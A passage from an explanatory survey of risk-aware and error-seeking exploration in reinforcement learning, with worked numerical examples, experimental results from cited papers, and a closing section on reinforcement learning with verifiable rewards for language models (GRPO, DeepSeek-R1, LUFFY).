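Risk(s, a) = λ × H(s, a) − (1 − λ) × E[r] / max |E[r]|

H(s, a) is the *entropy* of the next state, −Σ P(s′) log P(s′), which is zero when the outcome is certain and grows as the probability spreads over more outcomes. E[r] is the expected reward for the next move, which the formula divides by the largest absolute expected reward among the actions in that state. This term is subtracted, so an action with a higher expected reward counts as less risky. λ sets the balance between the two terms. García and Fernández describe the reward term as the expected return, but in the thesis it covers only the immediate reward, since the Q-value already covers the long term.

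Entropy alone is an odd measure of danger because it ignores how good or bad the outcomes are. Law compares two actions with an average reward of 100. The first gives a reward of 300 with probability 0.2 and 50 otherwise. The second has four possible outcomes: rewards of 210 and 190, with probability 0.2 each, and two separate outcomes with a reward of 33.3, with probability 0.3 each. Law considers the first action less risky because its effects are easier to predict, and its entropy is lower (0.50 against 1.37, using natural logarithms). But its rewards vary more, with a standard deviation of 100 against 82. Similarly, an action that leads to either of two equally safe cells with equal probability has a higher entropy than one with a 90% chance of falling off a cliff, so the reward term has to account for harm.

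The agent then combines risk with the Q-value:

U(s, a) = p × (1 − Risk(s, a)) + (1 − p) × Q(s, a)

and uses U in place of Q in the Boltzmann formula, so the probability of each action is proportional to exp(U/τ). The number p sets how much the agent cares about safety.

Suppose an agent must choose between a shortcut with a Q-value of 0.6 and a risk of 0.6, and a detour with a Q-value of 0.5 and a risk of 0.2. The temperature τ is 0.05.

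| p | U of the shortcut | U of the detour | Probability of the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 88% |
| 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 5% |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.03% |

With p = 0.5, the probability of the shortcut falls from 0.88 to 0.05, and the shortcut would need a Q-value of 0.9 to have an even chance of being chosen. The probability never reaches zero, so an agent that faces this choice 20 times still has a 62% chance of taking the shortcut at least once.

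The formula also makes the agent choose worse actions more often. If both actions had the same risk, the agent should prefer the better one, but with p = 0.5 it picks that action only 73% of the time instead of 88%. The cause is the factor 1 − p, which shrinks the differences between Q-values and so works like a higher temperature. Halving the temperature would restore the 88%. Law noticed that agents chose bad actions more often than desirable and attributed this to the safety term, which can be positive even for risky actions, but a term that is equal for both actions cancels out of the Boltzmann formula.

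The right value of p also depends on the size of the rewards. In Law's experiments, rewards lie between −1 and 1, so Q-values and risks are on a similar scale. On the cleaning robot's floor, where Q-values go up to 10, the same p would make risk matter much less.

### Results near a cliff

Law tested the method on 20-by-20 grids. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, falling off a cliff gives −1, and every other move gives 0. The agent moves as intended with probability 0.8 and otherwise slips into a cell beside the intended one. The cliff is close to the agent's route in one layout and far from it in the other. Each run lasted 100 episodes, and the results are averages over 20 runs.

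The risk values in these tests were calculated two moves ahead, so a move towards the edge already counted as risky. Most of the comparisons used *Sarsa*, which is similar to Q-learning but updates each estimate using the action the agent takes next instead of the best one available.

Calculating the risk requires a model of the grid, with the probability and reward of every outcome. Law first gave the program the true model. With the cliff close by, agents with intermediate values of p then scored better than plain Boltzmann exploration from the start. But the true model includes the locations of the cliffs, so this result shows the value of outside knowledge about risk, not that an agent can learn the risk in time.

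With p = 1, the agent considered only risk and ignored its Q-values. It wandered for about 40,000 steps per episode and fell in about 70% of episodes. Each step was very safe, with roughly one fall per 57,000 steps, but nothing drew the agent to the goal, so it stayed near danger until a slip ended the episode. It still learned from this wandering, and its policy for reaching the goal was fairly good in tests after training.

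When the program had to estimate the model from the agent's own moves, it needed twice as many episodes to reach the same training score. With Sarsa and the cliff close by, the risk-directed agent could lose its advantage over plain Boltzmann exploration, and its learned policy was sometimes worse. It stayed ahead with Q-learning, where the loss was smaller, and with Sarsa when the cliff was far away. In that layout, the agent can go straight to the goal and almost never needs an accurate estimate of the danger at the edge.

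Law also compared risk-directed agents with p = 0.6 to agents that seek out the states they have visited least often or least recently. With Sarsa, the risk-directed agents scored higher in training and testing in every case except with a learned model and a nearby cliff. They fell less often, so their episodes lasted longer and gave them more experience. But small grids with a visible penalty for each fall suit risk-directed exploration well, and Law had expected the layout with the distant cliff to favor it, since an agent that seeks out unvisited states will go to the cliff for no benefit.

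### Measuring risk by TD errors

A model of every state and action is impractical for a machine with many sensors. Gehring and Precup (2013), in *Smart Exploration in Reinforcement Learning using Absolute Temporal Difference Errors*, replaced it with a number that the agent can calculate from its TD errors. If the results of an action keep differing from the estimate, its TD errors stay large, and Gehring and Precup call the action less *controllable*. They define controllability as minus the average size of the TD error, so its highest possible value is zero. After each move, the agent updates its estimate:

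C(s, a) ← C(s, a) − α′ × (|δ| + C(s, a))

where δ is the TD error and α′ is a learning rate. This moves C a little closer to −|δ|. For example, if C is 0, α′ is 0.1 and the TD error is 4, C falls to −0.4, and another error of 4 lowers it to −0.76. The update takes almost no extra work, because the agent has already calculated δ to update its Q-value. Gehring and Precup use the plain size of the error instead of its square, since squares let a few extreme errors dominate the average.

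The agent then takes the action with the highest

Q(s, a) + ω × C(s, a)

where ω is the weight on controllability. This rule is greedy and gives no probabilities by itself. Gehring and Precup suggest adding randomness, and their experiments use an epsilon-greedy version. Suppose one move ends the episode with a reward of −1 and another ends it with a random reward between −12 and 10, with every value equally likely. Both have an average of −1, but their controllabilities are 0 and −5.5. With ω = 0.5, their scores are −1 and −3.75. With ε = 0.1, an agent that picks any action at random when it explores takes the unpredictable move 5% of the time. Using the same scores in the Boltzmann formula with a temperature of 1 would give 6%.

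Gehring and Precup's first test is a grid of 18 by 18 cells in which the agent has to find a goal. Each ordinary step gives a reward of −1, bumping into the outer wall gives −10, and leaving a cell in one of several "slippery" patches gives between −12 and 10. The slippery cells have the same average reward as ordinary cells but a mean absolute deviation of 5.5, so an agent that looks only at averages has no reason to avoid them. Over 10,000 runs of 2,400 episodes each, agents that used controllability learned faster than plain Sarsa and had less variable returns. Intermediate values of ω worked best.

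The reason they avoided the patches is less obvious. All the moves out of a slippery cell are about equally unpredictable, so controllability lowers their scores by about the same amount and hardly affects the choice. A move *into* the patch gives the ordinary reward of −1. Its TD error would be near zero if the Q-values inside the patch were steady, but the random rewards keep changing them. These changes probably produce the warning at the border, which would therefore be much weaker than −5.5.

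A variant of the update adds a discounted share of the next action's controllability, so low controllability later on more directly lowers the controllability of earlier actions. Gehring and Precup used it in a task where the agent can't tell some states apart. Two equally long paths lead to the goal, and one has a state that the agent can recognise with certainty. The agent settled on that path sooner when it used controllability. Giving controllability too much weight slowed learning because the agent explored too little.

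Gehring and Precup also tried the method on the simulated helicopter from the reinforcement learning competitions. Over 50 runs, both positive values of ω kept the helicopter in the air significantly longer than ω = 0, even though they had tuned the other settings for ω = 0. With ω = 50, flights improved dramatically early in training, but the agent became too cautious and ended up performing worse than the best policy.

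They suggest that caution helps here because one bad action can crash a helicopter, while staying in the air takes many good ones. The agent can also wait to try an unfamiliar action, because it will probably return to the same situation later. TD errors are large in states whose values the agent has not yet learned well, so the rule initially keeps it in stable or familiar states. As the Q-values improve, the error due to poor estimates disappears, leaving only the error due to randomness in the environment.

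The helicopter agent still departed from its preferred action about once in 20 moves because epsilon-greedy exploration picks random actions without regard to risk.

### When the danger is predictable

A fall that is certain to happen produces no TD error once the agent has learned to expect it. Suppose an engineer gives the stairwell a penalty of −10, and the cleaning robot drives into it repeatedly. If each fall halves the error in the Q-value, the TD errors shrink from 10 to 5, then 2.5. With α′ = 0.05, the controllability of the move drops to −0.84 over the first four falls, then climbs back towards zero. The move then counts as safe again by this measure, although the stairs are as dangerous as before, but the Q-value of about −10 keeps the robot away.

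Without the penalty, a strong preference for predictability can make the robot go down the stairs. Suppose it has two moves. One reaches the charger with probability 0.8 for a reward of 10, and otherwise ends the episode harmlessly with a reward of 0. The other goes straight into the stairwell, also with a reward of 0. The learned Q-values are 8 and 0. The move towards the charger has TD errors of 2 or −8, so its controllability is −3.2, while the stairwell move has a controllability of 0, the highest possible value. If ω is above 2.5, the greedy rule always chooses the stairs.

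Law's measure ranks the charger and the stairs correctly as long as λ isn't too high. With λ = 0.5, the risk is about −0.25 for the charger and 0 for the stairs, because the charger's high reward outweighs its uncertainty. With λ = 1, only entropy would count, and the stairs would again look safer.

In *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, Geibel and Wysotzki (2011) use a grid example to show that low variance can go with high danger, because an agent that heads for the error states gets a return of 0 almost every time. The grid has 6 by 6 cells, with eleven error states along two edges, one goal next to them and another in the opposite corner. Reaching a goal gives a reward of 1, and a move goes astray with probability 0.21.

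Their other example is a chemical tank. The controller gets its best possible return, 0, if it always keeps the outflow at 0.8. The return of that policy has no variance, but the policy doesn't account for the requirement that the tank level stay between 0.25 and 0.75. With average inflows, the level rises from 0.4 to 0.74, so slightly more inflow pushes it over the upper limit. Geibel and Wysotzki tried an existing algorithm that makes the controller more cautious by giving more weight to negative TD errors. It found the constant-outflow policy, and changing its caution setting made no difference.

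Risk here is the probability of ever reaching an error state. An agent can learn it much like a Q-value, by counting 1 for each error state without discounting. For the cleaning robot, the risk of driving down from B is 1 and stays at 1 however often the robot falls. On the grid, the policy that ignored risk scored 0.46 on average, and two ordinary cells had a risk above the chosen limit of 0.13. The policy with the lowest risk brought every ordinary cell below the limit and scored only slightly less, at 0.442.

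Geibel and Wysotzki build this probability into the agent's objective. García and Fernández suggest keeping it separate from the value function and using it only to direct exploration. An agent could then combine ordinary Q-values with a measure that detects predictable harm, provided someone has specified which states count as errors.

### The first accident

García and Fernández mainly object that neither Law's method nor Gehring and Precup's protects the agent until it has learned the risk values. They criticize Geibel and Wysotzki's approach for the same reason, since the agent must crash or go bankrupt repeatedly to estimate the probability of these outcomes.

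On the cleaning robot's first run, its risk estimates are all equal, as are its Q-values, so it is no safer than with plain Boltzmann exploration. Starting controllability at zero is particularly unhelpful because zero is the highest possible value, so an action the agent has never tried looks perfectly predictable.

Gehring and Precup point out that a deterministic environment poses no exploration problem, because trying each action once is enough. That is true for a program that can restart after every mistake, but a robot at the top of a stairwell that tried every action once would fall down the stairs.

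Generalisation helps a little. Gehring and Precup's version for large problems estimates controllability as a weighted sum of state features, so a bad experience in one place also lowers the estimate in similar places. A robot could avoid a stairwell it has never entered, but only after an accident somewhere similar.

An engineer can protect the agent earlier by supplying risk estimates trained beforehand. García and Fernández propose that the agent hand control to a teacher whenever it is in an unknown state or its risk measure passes a threshold. More recently, Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues designed an agent that estimates its risk from a range of beliefs about how likely each outcome is, and aims to keep violations within a bound throughout training.

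Law's rule and Gehring and Precup's rule both make dangerous actions less likely, but neither sets a limit on how often the agent may take them.

### Keeping the values and changing the weight

Advocates of risk-directed exploration have two main replies to the charge that it makes agents too cautious. First, they argue that caution affects only the choice of actions, so the agent still learns the true values. Gehring and Precup contrast this with methods that combine return and variance in a single objective, from which the agent can't recover the ordinary values. Second, Law argues that some loss of performance is acceptable if survival matters, and that for p < 1 the agent can still reach the best policy in the limit.

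This reply is stronger for Q-learning than for Sarsa, which both works mainly used, because Sarsa learns the value of the behavior the agent follows, including its detours. Neither algorithm can learn accurate values for places the agent never visits. In one of Law's tests, a patch of slippery ground lay between the agent and the goal. Plain Boltzmann exploration led straight through it, while agents that considered risk went around. In some of these tests, the cautious agents avoided the patch so completely that their values inside it didn't distinguish between the four directions. If such an agent later took more risks, it would have to learn the values there from scratch.

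The other reply is that the weight on risk can change. Gehring and Precup suggest lowering ω slowly during training, so that the agent starts cautiously and shifts to the best policy. Law suggests adjusting p to the circumstances, because an agent that always avoids risk will starve if a cliff lies between it and its only food. Law cites an experiment in which yellow-eyed juncos, which are small birds, chose between a steady supply of three seeds and an even chance of six or none. They preferred the steady supply at 19°C but the gamble at 1°C, when three seeds were too few to sustain them.

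In *Safe Option-Critic*, Jain, Khetarpal and Precup (2018) later added controllability to the objective. Their agent learns several skills that each last for many steps. It maximises the expected return plus ψ times the controllability of its starting choice, where controllability is calculated from squared TD errors. In a grid of four rooms, slippery cells gave rewards between −15 and 15 and ordinary cells gave 0. With ψ = 0.05, the agent visited the slippery cells less often and its returns varied less.

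They also trained agents on three Atari games. The table gives the average score over 100 games after training.

| ψ | MsPacman | Amidar | Q*bert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,285 | 761 | 16,881 |
| 0.05 | 2,481 | 569 | 17,642 |
| 0.10 | 2,711 | 925 | 14,490 |
| 0.15 | 2,056 | 781 | 1,478 |
| 0.25 | 2,290 | 459 | 298 |

In each game, some positive weight did better than a weight of zero, but no single positive weight did so in all three. Too high a weight could greatly lower the score, which fell by 98% in Q*bert. A designer therefore has to find the weight by trying several, and on a physical machine each trial can cause accidents.

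Jain and colleagues suggest starting the weight ψ at zero, so that the agent can explore, and raising it later to keep the agent out of unsafe states. Gehring and Precup do the opposite and lower the weight over time, which makes the agent most cautious when it is least skilled, but that is also when its risk estimates are worst. Raising the weight gives the agent time to learn accurate estimates, though it may have many accidents in the meantime. In a simulator, the choice depends on which schedule learns faster and reaches the higher final score. On a machine that can't survive a crash, neither schedule is enough unless someone supplies risk estimates before the agent's first move.

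## Should an exploring agent avoid uncertainty or seek it?

Gehring and Precup's agent avoids actions with large TD errors because it can't predict their results. Other researchers have built agents that seek these actions. A large TD error suggests that a Q-value is wrong, and the agent can correct it only by gathering more experience with that action.

Simmons-Edler, Eisner and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Prediction Error as an Exploration Objective in Deep RL*, introduced QXplore, an algorithm that trains two Q-functions together. One learns the task in the usual way, and the other uses the size of the first one's TD error, |δ|, as its reward. Each Q-function has its own policy and trains on batches drawn three quarters from that policy's experience and one quarter from the other's. The exploring policy keeps seeking out states where the task values are wrong, and the task policy learns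 from the data collected there.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues compared QXplore with random network distillation, a popular method that rewards an agent for reaching unfamiliar states. The two did about equally well when a simulated runner earned a reward only beyond a distant line. QXplore did much better when a robot arm had to move an object to a target that changed every episode. It also did better in a version of the running task where the runner lost 1 point per step after leaving the starting area, until it reached a reward of 100 per step. Late in training, QXplore's exploring policy would make the runner stop just short of the reward line or jump back and forth across it, because this kept producing errors.

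### Making error-seeking stable

An agent that maximizes the sum of its TD errors has a reason not to finish its task. Suppose reaching the goal produces an error of 5 and ends the episode, while wandering for another 100 steps produces an error of 0.1 per step. Ignoring discounting, wandering adds 10 to the sum, compared with 5 for reaching the goal.

Griesbach and D'Eramo (2025) fix this in *Learning to Explore in Diverse Reward Settings via Temporal-Difference-Error Maximization* by having the exploring policy seek the single largest error ahead instead of the sum of errors. The goal is then worth 5, and wandering is worth 0.1. Their method, Stable Error-seeking Exploration (SEE), also gives the exploring Q-function a summary of the current task values, because the errors change whenever those values do.

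At each step, the task policy and the exploring policy each propose an action. The agent picks between them with

probability of an action ∝ exp(its advantage over the other proposal)

where each policy's own Q-function measures the advantage of its proposal. If the task action is better by 2 points of return and the exploring action is better by 1 point of error, the agent explores with probability 1/(1 + e) = 27%. (The experiments halved both advantages first, which makes it 38%.)

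Griesbach and D'Eramo added SEE to two standard algorithms and tested them on eight simulated tasks, each with three kinds of reward. SEE made little difference when the reward tracked progress at every step, and helped somewhat when the agent was rewarded only for reaching the goal. It helped most when the agent was also penalized for every action, so that an agent that had not yet found the goal learned to do nothing. Without SEE, soft actor-critic, one of the two algorithms, never reached the goal in 20 runs of a pendulum task with this kind of reward. SEE did not improve results for a hopping robot under any of the three rewards, and it roughly doubles the computation.

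### Ignorance and randomness

A large TD error can come from the agent's ignorance or from randomness in the world, and |δ| alone doesn't distinguish the two. Suppose one lever gives a reward of 0 or 10 with equal probability, and the agent's estimate for it is already correct at 5. Another lever always gives 10, but the agent has never pulled it and its starting estimate is also 5. The next pull of either lever produces a TD error of size 5, so an agent that seeks or avoids large errors would treat the two levers alike.

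If the agent corrects half the error after each pull, the steady lever's error falls to 2.5, then 1.25, and is 0.01 on the tenth pull. The gamble's error still averages 5 after a thousand pulls. An error-seeking agent can therefore get stuck on the gamble, a weakness that Griesbach and D'Eramo acknowledge for random rewards. If a few early errors put an error-avoiding agent off the steady lever, it may never learn that this lever is safe and twice as good.

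Researchers call the agent's ignorance *epistemic* uncertainty and the world's randomness *aleatoric* uncertainty. One way to separate them is to train several Q-functions on different samples of the data. With enough experience, their estimates of the gamble's value will all approach 5, however random its payouts, but their estimates for a lever the agent has hardly tried will differ.

An agent gains little from seeking out randomness, since another coin flip teaches it almost nothing. Uncertainty that comes from ignorance can be worth seeking or avoiding, because an unfamiliar action may lead to a better reward or to a fall down a stairwell. The right choice depends on whether the agent can recover from a bad surprise. Simmons-Edler and colleagues themselves warn that, without further constraints, error-seeking may be unsuitable where failures have real consequences.

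### From risk-seeking to risk-averse

*Distributional reinforcement learning* estimates the whole spread of possible returns for each action, whereas ordinary Q-learning estimates only the average. It often stores this spread as *quantiles*. The quantile at τ = 0.25, for example, is the return that the action falls below a quarter of the time. Averaging the quantiles over all τ from 0 to 1 gives the ordinary Q-value.

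Suppose one action has four equally likely returns of 4, 5, 5 and 6, and another has 0, 2, 6 and 10. The averages are 5 and 4.5, so a risk-neutral agent picks the first. An agent that looks only at the best quarter of returns compares 6 with 10 and picks the second, while one that looks only at the worst quarter compares 4 with 0 and picks the first.

Oh, Kim and Yun (2022), in *Risk Perspective Exploration in Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, change the agent's attitude during training. With probability 1 − ε, it takes the action with the highest

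average of Z_τ(s, a) over τ between α and β

where Z_τ(s, a) is the return at quantile τ. Otherwise it acts at random. Training starts with α = 0.75 and β = 1, so the agent judges each action by its best quarter of returns. α then falls steadily to 0, which makes the agent risk-neutral. To make it risk-averse, the schedule goes on to lower β to 0.25.

They tested this on eight battles from the video game StarCraft, in which each unit is a separate agent. The table gives the final share of battles won, averaged over five runs.

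| Battle | Neutral throughout | Seeking, then neutral | Averse throughout | Seeking, then averse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3s5z (two equal armies) | 82% | 85% | 98% | 98% |
| 3s vs 5z (three shooters against five close fighters) | 42% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| MMM2 (a mixed army against a larger one) | 4% | 52% | 0.2% | 61% |
| Average of all eight | 45% | 58% | 36% | 49% |

Agents that stayed risk-seeking throughout failed in every battle. They tended to keep moving instead of attacking. Risk-averse agents attacked more, which helped when the team had to concentrate its fire but was useless in 3s vs 5z, where the shooters have to retreat between shots.

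The schedules lasted at most 50,000 of 8 million steps, so the very large gain in MMM2 came from changing less than 1% of training. Oh and colleagues tried three lengths, and longer schedules did worse in the battle where they compared them. The result is worth checking with more runs. The method also doesn't measure ignorance directly. Early in training, the predicted spread partly reflects the network's arbitrary starting values, and following these may be the main reason a risk-seeking agent explores. That does no harm in a game where losing a battle has no real consequences.

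### A critic trained on recorded accidents

For a machine that can break, the estimate of danger has to come before the exploration. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, train a *safety critic* on recorded accidents before the agent starts its task. The critic estimates the discounted probability of a future violation, such as hitting a wall. Its training target for each recorded move is

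c + (1 − c) × γ_risk × (estimated risk of the next action)

where c is 1 if the current state is a violation and 0 otherwise. The agent then works as follows:

1. A task policy, trained only on the reward, proposes an action.
2. If the critic's estimate for that action is at or below a threshold, the agent takes it.
3. Otherwise a *recovery policy*, trained only to lower the estimated risk, chooses the action.
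4. All three networks continue to learn from the results.

The discount γ_risk determines how early the warning comes. In one navigation task, γ_risk was 0.8 and the threshold was 0.3. A collision that is certain to happen in five steps counts as 0.8⁵ = 0.33 and triggers the recovery policy, while one six steps away counts as 0.26 and does not.

When the recovery policy takes over, the program stores the result under the action the task policy *proposed*. This is the first of the three ways of recording an intervention in the stairwell example, and it leaves the robot with no reason to avoid the stairs. Here the choice is deliberate, and without it the agent rarely completed its task. But the task policy may never learn to be safe by itself, so the critic has to stay in place permanently.

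Thananjeyan and colleagues measured the ratio of successes to violations during training. Recovery RL's ratio was 2 to 20 times as high as the next best method's in six simulated tasks, and 3 times as high in a task where a surgical robot arm had to avoid obstacles using camera images. Recovery RL had no violations in one of the navigation tasks.

These figures leave out the violations in the recorded data. For the surgical arm, the team recorded 6,000 moves by steering it towards the nearest obstacle, and 649 of them included a violation. In simulation, each task had 20,000 recorded moves, and the number of violations ranged from 363 for lifting a block without toppling others to 3,466 for a maze seen through a camera. The lifting task still went well with only 1,000 recorded moves, which would include about 18 violations at the same rate. Without any pretraining, performance was much worse.

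Recovery RL addresses the objection that agents learn about risk too late, but it needs recordings of accidents that someone has already caused. This is worthwhile when the accidents are gentle bumps under supervision, and the same recordings can serve several tasks. The method is unsuitable when even one accident would be unacceptable.

The critic can also miss a danger or detect it too late to avoid it. In the lifting task, the recovery policy was already in control in at least 95% of violations. On the surgical arm, it was in control in none of the violations, so the critic had failed to detect the danger.

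### Overestimating danger

Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, try to make exploration safe without recorded accidents. Their critic learns during the task from a signal that indicates only whether the agent has just failed. An extra training term raises the estimated danger of actions the current policy would take and lowers it for actions already in the data. This applies the pessimism of offline reinforcement learning to danger instead of value, so uncertainty about an action again counts against it.

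To choose an action, the program draws up to 100 candidates from the policy and takes the one with the lowest estimated danger. Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove that, with high probability, each new policy's chance of failure stays below a bound close to a chosen limit. If the limit tightens over time, the total number of failures grows only with the square root of the number of steps. In five simulated tasks, the method reduced failure rates by up to 50% compared with earlier methods.

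But even with the limit set to zero, there were "quite a few failures" early in training, because the critic was still inaccurate. The failure rate took about 500 episodes to drop below the limit. An agent that is pessimistic about unfamiliar actions still needs to know what failure looks like. A simulated car failed much less often when it was given 1,000 moves labelled safe or unsafe at the start.

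### Starting with a belief about risk

An engineer can also supply a rough belief about the world that the agent refines with experience. In *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* (Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2023), the agent keeps a count for every combination of state, action and next state. The starting counts, or *prior*, represent imaginary past experience. The counts give an expected risk and a variance, which shows how unsure the agent is about that risk.

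The agent also sees which cells within two moves are unsafe. For each action, the program calculates the expected probability of entering one of those cells within two moves, assuming the safest choice afterwards. It then adds a margin for ignorance:

Φ = expected risk + √(variance × C/(1 − C))

where C is the confidence the designer requires. The agent chooses among actions with Φ below a limit, favouring those with higher Q-values. If there are none, it takes the action with the lowest expected risk. C falls towards zero as the agent revisits a state, which makes it bolder in familiar places.

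This separates the two kinds of uncertainty. Suppose one action's counts amount to ten tries with one fall, and another's to 1,000 tries with 100 falls. Both have an expected risk of 10%. With C = 0.9, Φ is 37% for the first and 13% for the second, so a limit of 33% would rule out only the first action, which the agent knows little about. An untried action therefore doesn't look perfectly safe, whereas it does when controllability starts at zero.

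The main test was a 20-by-20 grid in which the agent had to cross a narrow bridge, with a 4% chance of slipping on each move. The results are averages over ten agents.

| Prior | Risk limit | Episodes | Crossings | Falls | Falls per 100 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative | 33% | 500 | 404.3 | 54.2 | 10.8 |
| Uninformative | 1% | 1,500 | 506.0 | 417.9 | 27.9 |
| Weak | 33% | 500 | 424.3 | 32.1 | 6.4 |
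| Weak | 1% | 500 | 384.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Accurate | 1% | 500 | 407.4 | 14.4 | 2.9 |
| Accurate | 0.33% | 500 | 421.3 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| None (Q-learning) | none | 1,500 | 414.6 | 990.5 | 66.0 |

With the uninformative prior, the stricter limit led to more falls. Every action near a hazard looked too risky, so the agent picked one at random and, if nothing bad happened, kept repeating it. One agent stayed in a cell close to danger until it slipped out.

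The weak prior was safer than the accurate one at the same limit. It overestimated the chance of slipping in any particular wrong direction, at 6.25% instead of the true 1%, which kept the agent further from the edge. The same pessimism was counterproductive when Mitta and colleagues added diagonal moves. With the weak prior and the 1% limit, the agent crossed only 17.6 times in 500 episodes and still fell 14.5 times.

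If the engineer already knows roughly how the machine moves, the agent can be given a prior without any accidents. But the agent also needs a sensor that recognises unsafe cells in advance, and knowing which cells are unsafe is a large part of what the cleaning robot lacks. Keeping counts for every transition becomes impractical when the states are camera images.

### A guide that has learned only to be safe

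Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*, have the agent make its mistakes in a simulator or laboratory, before anyone has chosen the task. A *guide* policy trains there with a limit on harm and a reward for moving as far as possible at each step, so it learns to cover ground safely. A second policy, the *student*, then learns the real task:

1. The student controls the start of each episode.
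2. After the first unsafe event, the guide takes over until the episode ends.
3. The student learns from all the data, with a bonus for actions that the guide would be likely to take. The bonus shrinks as the student becomes safer.

In three simulated navigation tasks, only this method and one other stayed within the harm limit throughout training on the real task, and the other had help from an expert that had already learned that task. Continuing to train a safe policy on the new task was not enough to keep it safe.

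"Safe" here means that the average harm per episode stays below a limit, and the guide steps in only after something has gone wrong. That works for a robot that may brush against a few obstacles, but the cleaning robot would already have fallen down the stairwell. The comparison also leaves out the guide's own accidents. Yang and colleagues argue that one guide can serve many tasks, so its training becomes negligible when divided among them. This is reasonable if the guide trains in a simulator whose dangers match the real ones. Their proof that the guide remains safe also assumes this match.

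### Where each attitude has won

Error-seeking has worked best in simulated tasks where the agent can fail freely and its main difficulty is finding any reward, as in the tasks with changing targets and those with penalized actions. Caution has worked better where a single mistake ends the episode, as in Law's cliff tasks, Gehring and Precup's helicopter task and the slippery bridge task.

In those tasks, caution can also speed up learning. On the bridge, most of the cautious agents found a nearly optimal route within 150 to 300 episodes. When Q-learning succeeded, it took 300 to 1,500 episodes because it kept falling before it reached the far side. Simmons-Edler and colleagues expect their method to be inefficient where many states have large penalties unrelated to any reward, since the agent would investigate them all.

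These comparisons come from different tasks and base algorithms. Griesbach and D'Eramo, for instance, compared SEE only with the algorithms they had added it to. So the evidence is a better guide to where each attitude works than to how much better one is than the other.

An agent that estimates reward and harm separately can also seek out unfamiliar rewards while avoiding unfamiliar dangers. Yang and colleagues' guide does something similar by exploring as widely as it can within a limit on harm. Without its reward for movement, the guide was still safe but explored a much smaller area, and its students needed more practice to learn the task.

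## How is outside knowledge used when language models are trained by reinforcement learning?

A language model that practises maths problems can fail without causing harm, just like a program that plays Go. But on a hard problem it may never produce a correct answer to learn from, which is the same difficulty as in the corridor of 20 choices.

The language model is the policy, and the problem it is asked to solve is the starting state. Each action adds a *token* (a word or part of a word), and a complete answer is an episode. A program compares the final result with the known solution, or runs the model's code against tests, and returns a reward of 1 or 0. Researchers call this *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*.

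### Learning from a group of answers

A widely used algorithm for this is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. It works as follows:

1. The model samples a group of answers to the same problem.
2. The checker gives each answer i a reward rᵢ.
3. The program calculates the advantage of each answer:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of the rewards in the group)

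4. It makes the tokens of above-average answers more likely and those of below-average answers less likely, in proportion to the advantage.

GRPO is a simpler version of PPO. PPO estimates advantages with a critic, which for language models is usually about as large as the model itself, while GRPO uses the group's average. It keeps PPO's limit on each update by maximising

min[ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A]

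where ρ is the new probability divided by the old one, and "clip" keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Developers often add a small penalty for moving away from a reference model.

If 4 of 16 answers are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If only one is correct, its advantage is 3.87, so rare successes have a strong effect. But if all 16 fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

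If each answer has a 0.001 chance of being correct, only about 1.6% of groups of 16 answers contain a correct one. DeepSeek trained its model R1 on 32 problems per update, with 16 answers to each problem. If every problem had been this hard, about 60% of the updates would have contained no correct answer.

### Pretraining as initial knowledge

Without pretraining, a model would be far less likely to write a given answer. If it chose uniformly among 100,000 tokens, it would write a particular ten-token answer about once in 10⁵⁰ attempts.

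In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested how much a model needs beyond pretraining. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with reinforcement learning alone, without first giving it worked solutions to learn from. Its score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It also learned to write longer answers, check its work and try alternative approaches.

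R1-Zero started from a model pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens, including a lot of mathematics and code, so "Zero" means something different here than in AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play. Guo and colleagues say that the model learned from this text to produce plausible solutions, from which reinforcement learning could pick out the good ones. Some web pages in the pretraining data contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so the model may have learned from those models indirectly.

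R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. The team therefore began training DeepSeek-R1 with *supervised fine-tuning* (behaviour cloning applied to a pretrained language model) on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning. They then used reinforcement learning, fine-tuned the model again on a broader collection of examples, and finished with more reinforcement learning.

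| Test (score in %) | R1-Zero | R1 after the first examples | R1 after the first reinforcement learning | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 79.8 |
| Chinese school mathematics olympiad | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 78.8 |
| Graduate-level science questions | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.5 |
| Following instructions | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 83.3 |

Guo and colleagues describe the 59.0% on AIME as a partial degradation compared with R1-Zero, but it is a very large gain over the pretrained model's 15.6% from a few thousand examples. They argue that human solutions can limit a model because people often leave out the steps where they reflect and check. R1-Zero's lead over the final R1 on the olympiad and science questions fits that argument, but it is weak evidence because R1 was also trained for readability and general helpfulness, and its reward for keeping to one language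 slightly lowered performance.

### Putting an expert's solution in the group

When a model can't solve a problem, the most direct remedy is to add a correct solution to the group of answers it learns from. *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called LUFFY. Each group contains seven of the model's own answers and one solution written by DeepSeek-R1. LUFFY doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so an answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average.

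If all seven of the model's answers fail and only the expert's solution succeeds, the average reward is 1/8. The expert's solution then has an advantage of 0.875, and each failed answer has an advantage of −0.125. If four of the seven succeed, the expert's advantage falls to 0.375, the same as for the model's own correct answers. If all seven succeed, it is zero. The model therefore imitates the expert less on problems it solves more often, without the schedule that DAPG needed in robot control.

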